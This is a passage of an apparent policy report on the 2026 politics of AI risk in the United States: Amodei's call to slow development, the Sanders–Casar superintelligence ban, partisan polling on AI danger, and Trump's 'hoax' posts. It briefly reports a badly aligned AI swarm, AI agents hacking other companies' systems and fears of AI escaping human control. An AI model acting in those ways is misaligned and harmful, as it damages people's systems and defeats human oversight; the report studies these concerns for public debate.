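Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and in it he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the start of summer. The second was the swarm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

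He had not wanted a pause in 2023 because, he argued, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their faults would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models show the faults that researchers need to fix, so he thought an extra year or two would now be well spent. He said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Some of these warnings should persuade a sceptic more than others. Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger publicly contradicted his employer, so neither had an obvious commercial motive. Amodei had more to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but concluded that the public should stop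 entrusting Amodei with so much power. Sacks, on the other side politically, had reached a similar conclusion about the companies.

Bannon took the executives' candour as a confession, telling Curi that "the Oligarchs" were finally admitting they had "lied from the beginning" about developing AI without guardrails. A frank warning from a company can convince people of the danger while making them trust the company less. That may suit the institute, which wants rules, but not Amodei, who wants the companies to help write them. Trump attacked Amodei and called the fears a hoax.

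### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

The institute had already arranged a meeting in Washington for 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The advertised speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Coxon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, union leaders and two Hollywood actors. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (NPR, 2026) described the meeting's purpose as convincing Congress to work faster.

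Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie", and he accused Congress of being "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Curi also reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) that Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" in the same speech. A Republican senator could repeat the line about apple pie, but the remark about Trump would have made it harder to be seen agreeing with Sanders.

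Sanders also warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". The two men agreed most easily about the power of technology companies, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had in 2023.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed over what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating at home. He thought Congress would take too long to slow AI down, so it would "have to be executive action", which meant his plan depended on Trump, who had dismissed the danger the day before.

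The table sets out what the plain speakers asked for.

| Who | Limit on AI | When it would end | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the October 2025 statement | Ban on superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nothing specific |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools to slow development if needed | Not stated | An international effort |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower gains in capability, without a halt | Not stated | Coordination where possible |
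| Bannon, September 2026 | Slowdown by executive action | Not stated | No American chips or technology |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Pause ends when a regulator has set safety rules | Agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere |

Speaking plainly about the danger did not produce an agreed policy, but it did make the disagreement visible. By contrast, someone reading a lobbying paper on "AI security" might not learn whether its sponsor wanted a treaty with China or a blockade.

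### Mike Rogers changes his position

The best single piece of evidence for the strategy is the response of Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for an open Senate seat in Michigan, one of the year's most competitive races. Basu reported that Rogers said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Amodei wrote about losing control of AI systems, a risk that security-minded advocates tend to leave out, and did not tailor his argument to conservatives.

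Rogers may have had other reasons. On 20 August, more than three weeks before the essay, he had supported a pause on building data centres in Michigan while running against a progressive Democrat, so slowing AI fitted a position he already held. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) described data centres as a battleground in that race. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* counted him and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, among Trump's supporters who openly contradicted the president on AI before the midterms. Both men supported moratoriums on data centres in their states.

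His statement is therefore stronger evidence that a Republican could safely endorse a plain warning than that the warning changed his mind. If fear of AI had become purely a Democratic signal, a Republican nominee in a close race would have risked losing his own party's voters by expressing it.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, it included a new Cabinet-level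 Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Sanders announced this bill five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon and Amodei did not prompt it, but their warnings gave it a much larger audience. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a private briefing that day with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

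The statement Bannon signed called for a prohibition that scientists and the public could end, but the bill from Sanders and Casar would make the prohibition permanent and add a federal department. A conservative who fears superintelligence might still oppose creating another Cabinet agency, especially one that a later Democratic president would run. Sanders and Casar are on the left, and they chose the left's usual remedy for corporate misconduct, a new federal regulator.

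Democrats also responded to the warnings more quickly as a party. Obama privately urged them to make AI a top priority, and Hakeem Jeffries called his members together to discuss what to do. Basu judged that they were "coalescing around urgency" but had no agreed policy. If Democrats campaign on the danger while most Republican leaders play it down, stating the risk plainly could strengthen the partisan association it was meant to prevent.

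Some of the response also came from the right. In November, Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, took a position much closer to Amodei's than to Sanders's.

### How far the warnings moved Congress

The warnings clearly raised the pressure on Congress. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick path to a law. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto one bill. If those senators were John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the article probably overstated the post's effect, since Thune and Klobuchar were already partners on AI.

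Support for that bill was uneven even among people who wanted action. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI liked the talks best, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared they would let the industry police itself. By 28 September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described a relatively toothless measure on AI's electricity costs as the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms.

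The effect of plain language is hard to separate from the effect of events. Hawley and Blumenthal cited hacking by AI agents when they asked for a vote on their testing bill in September, and the hacking would have alarmed them however advocates described it. The October 2025 statement is a better test because it came before the hacking. It drew a huge number of signatures, but no prominent politician took up its central demand until the following September.

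### Using both arguments

Some people already combine plain warnings with the language of competition. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wanted to keep chip export controls while the United States pursued safety talks with China.

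His two arguments are compatible if chip controls hold Chinese laboratories back far enough for American ones to slow down. He rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Sanders fears the same loss of control but would pause and seek a treaty. Advocates who cite rivalry with China as a second reason for safety rules make some rules easier to win, but they also give opponents an argument against the strictest ones, which Mike Johnson used when he rejected a moratorium.

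The Center for AI Safety instead has different parts of the organisation speak to different audiences. Its newsletter praised the breadth of the coalition behind the superintelligence statement, months after its lobbying arm had reframed its requests in terms of security. Leicht's objection still applies, because lawmakers can read both.

Advocates on each side differ less on honesty than their wording suggests. AE Studio had warned against faking allegiance, and it still told conservatives about uncontrolled AI when it pitched to them. Lori Trahan's bill covers catastrophic risk in terms a security official would recognise. She also spoke at the Assembly, where she said the bill should "just be the start", Roll Call reported.

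In November, John Hickenlooper, a newly re-elected Democratic senator from Colorado, argued that Democrats should both race China and regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, and he doubted that AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). The aviation comparison is useful for advocates who want to make both arguments, because regulators can ground an American aircraft because it might crash, and they don't need to show that a foreign enemy would be flying it.

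## Whether voters are divided by party on AI risk

Republican and Democratic voters differ on AI risk, but less than the Republican platform suggests. In the autumn of 2026 most Republican voters wanted stricter regulation of AI, though they were less alarmed than Democrats and cared more about staying ahead of China. The gap is recent and opened mainly because liberals became more worried.

### How the gap opened

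YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, a change that could easily be chance. Conservatives had been slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned, but by 2026 liberals were more likely by 17 points.

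Conservatives were about as worried about AI in 2026 as they had been in 2023, even though Trump, Vance and Sacks all played down the danger or attacked the people who warned of it during that time. This makes it harder to argue that Republican leaders talked their voters out of worrying.

The leaders may still have kept conservatives from becoming more worried. Events such as faster progress and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems might, on their own, have raised concern by 10 points in both groups. If so, something must have cancelled the rise among conservatives, and reassurance from their own party is an obvious candidate. But if events changed nobody's mind, conservatives' unchanged views need no explanation, and liberals became more worried for other reasons, perhaps because they distrusted a president who had embraced the AI industry. In that case the issue did become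 partisan, but Democrats' supporters were the ones responding to a cue. YouGov's figures fit both explanations.

Comparing only 2023 with 2026 may also hide changes in between. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, three weeks after Biden signed his order and twelve days before Trump promised to cancel it, YouGov asked 1,989 adults, and 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults taken between 27 November and 3 December 2024.

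Concern seems to have fallen by about 10 points before Trump returned to office and Vance spoke in Paris. Many people may simply have got used to chatbots. If conservatives' concern fell too, it later returned to its earlier level, even though their leaders were mostly telling them not to worry.

Another study found no clear political divide as late as October 2025. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning, measured how worried Americans were about 16 possible problems with AI. It reported that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

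Clearer Thinking's statistical model used people's characteristics to predict how worried they were, but explained only 8% of the variation between them. A guess based on those characteristics would be only about 4% more accurate than guessing the average for everybody. This result is consistent with YouGov's, because an average over 16 worries can hide a difference on one of them, such as extinction. But the weak prediction makes it less likely that AI had already become a general test of party loyalty by then.

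### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about AI risk again in September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and after Trump dismissed the fears on the 14th. Respondents were therefore answering during a national alarm, and some had just heard the president's view of it.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, has the most detailed party figures. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives party figures from an Economist/YouGov poll of Americans from 18 to 21 September. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a poll that Politico published on 16 September. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

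The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel designed to represent the whole population. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a margin of error of 2.9 points. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the results, and the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026) gives more detail on the parties.

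The table separates the pollsters' three questions because someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose regulation, or want regulation and still oppose slowing down while China keeps going. A dash means the table has no figure for that group.

| Issue | Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | AI's risks are "very serious" | Economist/YouGov | – | 53% | 45% | 29% |
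| | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | Politico | 63% | – | – | – |
| | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | CBS News | Most | – | – | – |
| | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac | 73% | – | – | – |
| | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos | 62% | – | – | – |
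| Should the government act? | Supports stricter regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos | – | 80% | – | 61% |
| | AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Quinnipiac | 86% | – | – | – |
| | Extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control | AP-NORC | About 80% | Most | – | Most |
| Is slowing down worth it? | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 64% | About 75% | – | About 50% |
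| | Companies should stop or slow down | Quinnipiac | 77% | – | – | – |
| | Puts safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI* | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| | Acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries | Politico | Split | – | – | – |

### Whether people think the risk is real

Between 62% and 73% of people expressed fear for humanity's future in the Politico, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls. Majorities that large can't consist only of one party's loyal supporters. The parties did differ in how serious they considered AI's risks, with Democrats almost twice as likely as Republicans to call them "very serious" in the Economist/YouGov poll.

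That question was about AI's risks in general, so someone who expects to lose a job and someone who fears extinction could have given the same answer. More people worry about jobs. According to International Business Times, 84% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration, an issue Republicans have campaigned on for years.

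Many of those who fear catastrophe worry more about people than about AI itself. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents said humans using AI to do harm worried them more, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This supports advocates who warn about terrorists and foreign adversaries, but laws aimed only at misuse would not address the main worry of a third of the public.

### Whether the government should regulate

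Stricter regulation was supported by 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats. In Ipsos's poll of autumn 2023, more than 70% of both parties had supported many of the measures in Biden's order. These results don't show that Republican support fell, because the questions were different. Testing and standards are specific and sound modest, while many conservatives dislike the phrase "stricter government regulation" on any subject.

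Republicans were also less critical of the Trump administration than voters overall. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Only a third of Republicans criticised the administration, according to 蕃新聞. Since 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules, at least 28% must have wanted them without criticising the administration.

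Those people may have believed that Trump was already dealing with the problem. Ipsos began its interviews the day after he hosted AI executives at the White House to sign a commitment to safety values. If so, they were judging AI by its risks even though they judged the president by his party, and they would probably support a testing law that Trump backed.

Republican support is weaker for limits on data centres, which Trump openly favours building. Only 43% of Republicans wanted to limit their construction, against 69% of Democrats and 55% of independents. Such limits have more to do with electricity bills and local nuisance than with catastrophic risk, so the poll is weak evidence of how voters view tests of frontier models. But it shows that Republican voters can divide over a proposal once it has a definite drawback.

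### Whether slowing down is worth losing ground to China

In polls, the parties come closest to a real dispute over China. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition and economic growth, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment. Most people in both parties agreed about human control and protecting workers.

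In Politico's poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. Goddard reported that Trump's voters were particularly likely to care about keeping the lead. These voters can therefore believe Amodei about the danger and still agree with Sacks that slowing down would be worse.

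Americans seem much more willing to slow AI development when poll questions don't mention another country. In a Quinnipiac poll, some 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down. More than half of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

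Poll questions that don't mention China probably overstate support for a slowdown, because voters would hear about China in any real campaign over one. But Politico's question mentions only the possibility of falling behind, not ways to prevent it. Some voters who reject slowing down alone might accept a proposal like Amodei's, which would try to avoid falling behind by keeping chip controls and coordinating with other countries.

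### Why the size of the gap varies

The gap between Democrats and Republicans varied by question, from 7 points on putting safety ahead of innovation to 19 on stricter regulation, 24 on whether the risks are "very serious" and 26 on limits on data centres. Quoting only one of these figures can make the parties appear to agree or to be far apart.

Part of the variation comes from which answers a pollster counts as concern. Quinnipiac's 73% combined 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, so counting only "very concerned" would have cut the result almost in half. The same choice can change the gap between the parties. Suppose 50% of Democrats are very concerned and 30% somewhat concerned, compared with 28% and 42% of Republicans. The gap is 22 points if only "very concerned" counts, but 10 points if both answers count, since the totals are then 80% and 70%. The Economist/YouGov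 figures count only "very concerned," which is one reason they show such a large gap between the parties.

The gap between liberals and conservatives also tends to be wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because each party includes self-described moderates, whom the first comparison leaves out. In a YouGov survey published by March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the chance that "a technology", not specified as AI, would end the human race. That 9-point gap is about half as wide as the later one between liberals and conservatives. The groups compared, the question wording and the timing all differed, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

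Questions about human extinction also inflate the total who report concern in both parties, because many people have never thought about the subject until a stranger asks, and "somewhat" concerned is an easy, polite answer. This shouldn't affect comparisons over time as long as the wording stays the same, so the change among liberals is the most useful number here.

The 7-point gap is the most relevant result for judging whether the word "safety" has become Democratic. In the poll published as *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans said they put safety first on AI, and 18% chose innovation, the word their leaders prefer. The question did not define "safety", so respondents could have been thinking of children, jobs or killer robots, and their answers should not be counted as support for any particular bill. But Republicans would not have chosen "safety" by four to one if they had come to associate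 the word with Democrats.

### Republican voters and the president

In the same poll, about 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. About 95% of Democrats disapproved of Trump and 86% disapproved of his AI policy, so their views of his AI policy matched their opinion of him much more closely than Republicans' did.

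Pollsters also asked whether Trump himself put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Since 73% of Republicans preferred safety, at least 15% must have preferred it while believing that Trump preferred innovation. Those voters had not followed what they saw as his lead, at least not yet. The real share is probably larger, but the figures don't show how the two answers overlapped.

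The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample. If about a third of respondents were Republicans, the margin for them alone was around 7 points, so the 15% is a rough estimate. The timing matters more, because interviews began the day after Trump dismissed the fears about AI, and many Republicans would not have heard about it yet. A party cue can take months of repetition to work, and the 42% of Republicans who still had no opinion of his AI policy could move either way.

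Individual voters give reasons that don't closely follow party lines. One Republican in New Mexico told the Associated Press that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that its speed didn't bother her. A truck driver in Minnesota mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and couldn't say where it would all end.

### An issue neither party owns

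In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. But on crime, 43% agreed with Republicans and 29% with Democrats, and Democrats led by 14 points on both health care and the environment. Neither party "owned" AI nationally, to use the term Jacobson and colleagues applied to the states.

An AP-NORC poll at the end of September found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it, while roughly three in ten in each party thought neither party was. Although 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, that had not led to much confidence in his opponents.

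Both parties therefore have room to take up AI safety, but they gain less from doing so because voters don't feel strongly about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, the issue most Americans cared about most, 蕃新聞 reported. A senator who votes against an AI safety bill that 61% of Republican voters would like may lose nothing if few of them choose a candidate on that basis. Polls that ask people whether they support something usually don't show whether it would affect their vote, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes.

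### What would show that cues or messages change minds

The polls above can't separate the effect of party cues from that of events, because voters had already heard from politicians, companies and the news when they answered. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a cue. Researchers would divide Republicans into three groups and describe the same policy to each, such as a government review of new models before release. They would tell one group that Biden wanted it, tell another that Trump wanted it, and not tell the third who wanted it. Because people would be assigned to groups at random, any sizeable difference in support would come from the name. The experiment would be unusually easy to design because both presidents had a policy on checking new models.

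An experiment on party cues would need about 1,570 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people includes perhaps 330 Republicans. If researchers split them into two groups, they could reliably detect only effects of about 15 points or more. A small experiment that finds no difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that party cues have no effect.

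The same design could test the advocates' advice about messages. One group would read that testing prevents a catastrophe, another that it keeps dangerous technology from China, and another that it protects children. Researchers would then need to ask every group about the same bill, because the China message might increase support for chip controls without increasing support for testing American models.

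Without that comparison, polls can suggest only which messages appeal to widely shared views. Most people in both parties say it is important to keep AI under human control. Competition with China appeals more to Republicans, but slightly fewer than half of adults rate it as highly important. Concern for children may have the broadest appeal. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

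If most Republican voters already want AI under human control, arguing for it won't change many of their minds. Their support might still matter to a Republican lawmaker who assumes that his voters agree with Trump. The groups that reframed their case around security were mostly addressing members of Congress and their staff, who also listen to party leaders, donors and companies.

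## Whether Republicans follow the president on AI risk

Members of Congress have more reason than voters to repeat what a president of their own party says, since he can turn their supporters against them. On 14 September 2026 Trump gave them a clear position to repeat when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In Iowa he had earlier attacked Biden's order as censorship, and the Republican platform had condemned the order without denying that AI could be dangerous.

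### The "hoax" posts

Trump acknowledged a need for some AI regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces", PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. A day later, he wrote on his social network Truth Social that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

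Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks had accused the same companies of wanting regulation to protect them from rivals, and one rule is unlikely to do both. Trump added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, thereby conceding that an AI company can do something the government ought to stop.

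Trump's posts were partisan from the start. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, he told the audience of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

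On 19 September Trump put AI on a list of hoaxes "all generated by the Radical Left Dumocrats". The list also included Russia, global warming, both impeachments and "Men in Women's Sports", as Earle reported in *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’* (2026). It tied AI to party so openly that a Republican who had never thought about the issue could tell which side to take.

The accusation fitted the facts poorly. The executives asking for more oversight that week included Elon Musk, who had put at least $250 million into Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump also wrote that the campaign had begun with a "crazed" attack on data centres. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) compares that claim with a Siena College and New York Times poll in which 61% of likely voters and 47% of Republicans opposed new data centres for AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said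 the data centre companies had dug their own grave. People oppose data centres for many reasons besides fear of AI, but Trump himself had linked the two.

### The Republicans who defended him

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Trump's phrase "all other things bad" had covered much more than that. Johnson was responding to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of roughly a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. His version didn't contradict that estimate, which also implies that people will probably survive.

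Johnson pointed out that the election was 49 days away and suggested that somebody had manufactured a catastrophe for it. Vice President Vance questioned why AI companies suddenly wanted the government to rein them in, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) reported that some congressional Republicans were following Trump's lead. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) described growing Republican scepticism about why industry leaders were raising the alarm.

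Much of this support for Trump came from distrust of the companies. Ted Cruz had complained that companies were seeking protection from competitors, but he was also helping to write a bill on biological and nuclear risks the same month. A senator can think Dario Amodei is acting in Anthropic's interest and still want its models tested.

### The Republicans who disagreed

The cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, asked Republican lawmakers about the hoax claim that week. More than a dozen took the risks seriously, which the channel called an "unusually broad break with Trump", according to Raw Story's summary of its report, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

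Their reasons differed. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax", and that whoever was telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Vance did not mention this danger, loss of control, in Paris, and Romney's licensing bill did not cover it. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters rather than about whether AI is dangerous.

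Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, House members who usually support Trump, also disagreed with him on the record. Norman didn't see the concerns as a hoax, and Van Drew told his colleagues not to be "cavalier".

These interviews can't show what share of the party agreed. A dozen is less than 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and Republicans who agreed with Trump had less reason to seek out a channel with a mostly liberal audience. The interviews do show that a Republican could publicly contradict Trump by name on AI seven weeks before an election.

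Some of them risked little by doing it. Tillis was retiring. Josh Hawley, who also argued that Congress should regulate, was in the middle of a six-year term, as were Cramer and Kennedy. Almost every state had held its primaries, so Trump couldn't quickly back a challenger against a House member either.

Republican senators were also defying Trump on other subjects. Weaver (2026) reported in June, in *Senate Republicans Are 'Past the Boiling Point' With Trump*, that once loyal members were more willing to oppose him. Some of the disagreement over AI may reflect Trump's weaker influence over senators in general. If so, a more popular Republican president who repeated the hoax claim might have persuaded more of them.

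### Disagreeing in words and backing a bill

MS NOW found that most of the Republicans it spoke to thought their party's position should not be Trump's but struggled to say what it should be. Raw Story's summary names seven of them. Of those seven, only Hawley is also among the nine Republicans who sponsored or negotiated frontier AI bills in 2025 and 2026. Nick Langworthy of New York agreed with Hawley that Congress had a legitimate role.

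Tillis and Johnson disagreed about whether the danger was real but agreed, for the time being, that the companies should deal with it. Tillis contradicted Trump more bluntly than almost anyone, but told Roll Call that regulation should start with industry. He wanted the companies to set up "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves and what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Congress "could codify some of them", he said. Johnson, who defended Trump, also wanted the companies to police themselves.

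John Thune, the Senate majority leader, broadly praised Trump's approach but said that at least "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary, and he was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar. Republicans who avoid criticising the president may do more to get a law passed than those who criticise him publicly.

Senator Josh Hawley wanted companies to be liable for harm their models caused, which conflicted directly with Trump's preference for voluntary standards. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarising Politico, reported that Democrats praised his hearing on rogue agents. Politico expected him to have a role in writing AI legislation in 2027 whichever party won the midterms. It also quoted Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, who thought politicians who took up the issue would probably win voters from outside their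 own party.

Opposing Trump is politically riskier for Republicans once a bill could pass. In April, White House officials pressed Republican state legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills, Axios reported, and people familiar with the talks described this as pressure to weaken or abandon them. Republicans in Congress have not yet faced that pressure over a vote on a frontier AI bill, because no such bill has reached the floor of either chamber. In September, some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The House recessed anyway, which spared Republicans a vote that would have shown how many of them would act on what they had said about AI risk.

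### The split inside the White House

Trump's own officials disagreed too. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had renamed the AI Safety Institute, wanted the federal government to stay out of the way, The Atlantic reported.

The Wall Street Journal traced the dispute to an executive order on testing. On 21 May Trump postponed signing it while technology executives were on their way to the White House ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

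Sacks had talked Trump out of signing a stronger version of the order in a last-minute phone call, according to the Journal's account, which The Daily Beast summarised in *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. Wiles and Bessent then began meeting almost daily with other worried officials, and eventually persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version, the June order that asked companies for 30 days. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them in arguing for more oversight.

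By mid-September, Trump had rejected a plan for an industry-funded regulator on the advice of Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Musk had publicly called for more government oversight, but he apparently wanted a different kind. None of the three is a Republican officeholder. Trump seems to have adopted the views of technology executives on AI and then passed them on to his party, which may be why so few Republicans in Congress were ready to defend them.

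These accounts rely on unnamed officials, who usually talk to reporters because they want to win an argument. But The Atlantic, the Journal and Axios all placed Wiles and Bessent on the same side. It is less clear what worried them. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that officials were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. Officials who fear an economic crash might want very different rules from those who fear a runaway AI system.

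### From the AI Force to the Super Intelligence Force

In the post that blamed Democrats, Trump also promised an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar". He said the government would be "looking for BAD" through the existing criminal justice system. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* reported the promise together with the list of hoaxes. Trump denied the danger and promised an office to watch for it in the same post. Congress had created the Space Force by law, as Stan noted, but Trump had no such law for AI.

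In early October the idea became a task force on "super intelligence", which Trump called the Super Intelligence Force. He had been asking his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, with choices including "Superior Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Trump meant "super intelligence" as a compliment, but the people who signed the 2025 statement had used nearly the same word for something they wanted to ban.

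Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and new AI czar, leads the group. His co-chair, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had opposed Biden's order. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group has 120 days to finish its work and must reconcile the rival camps. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

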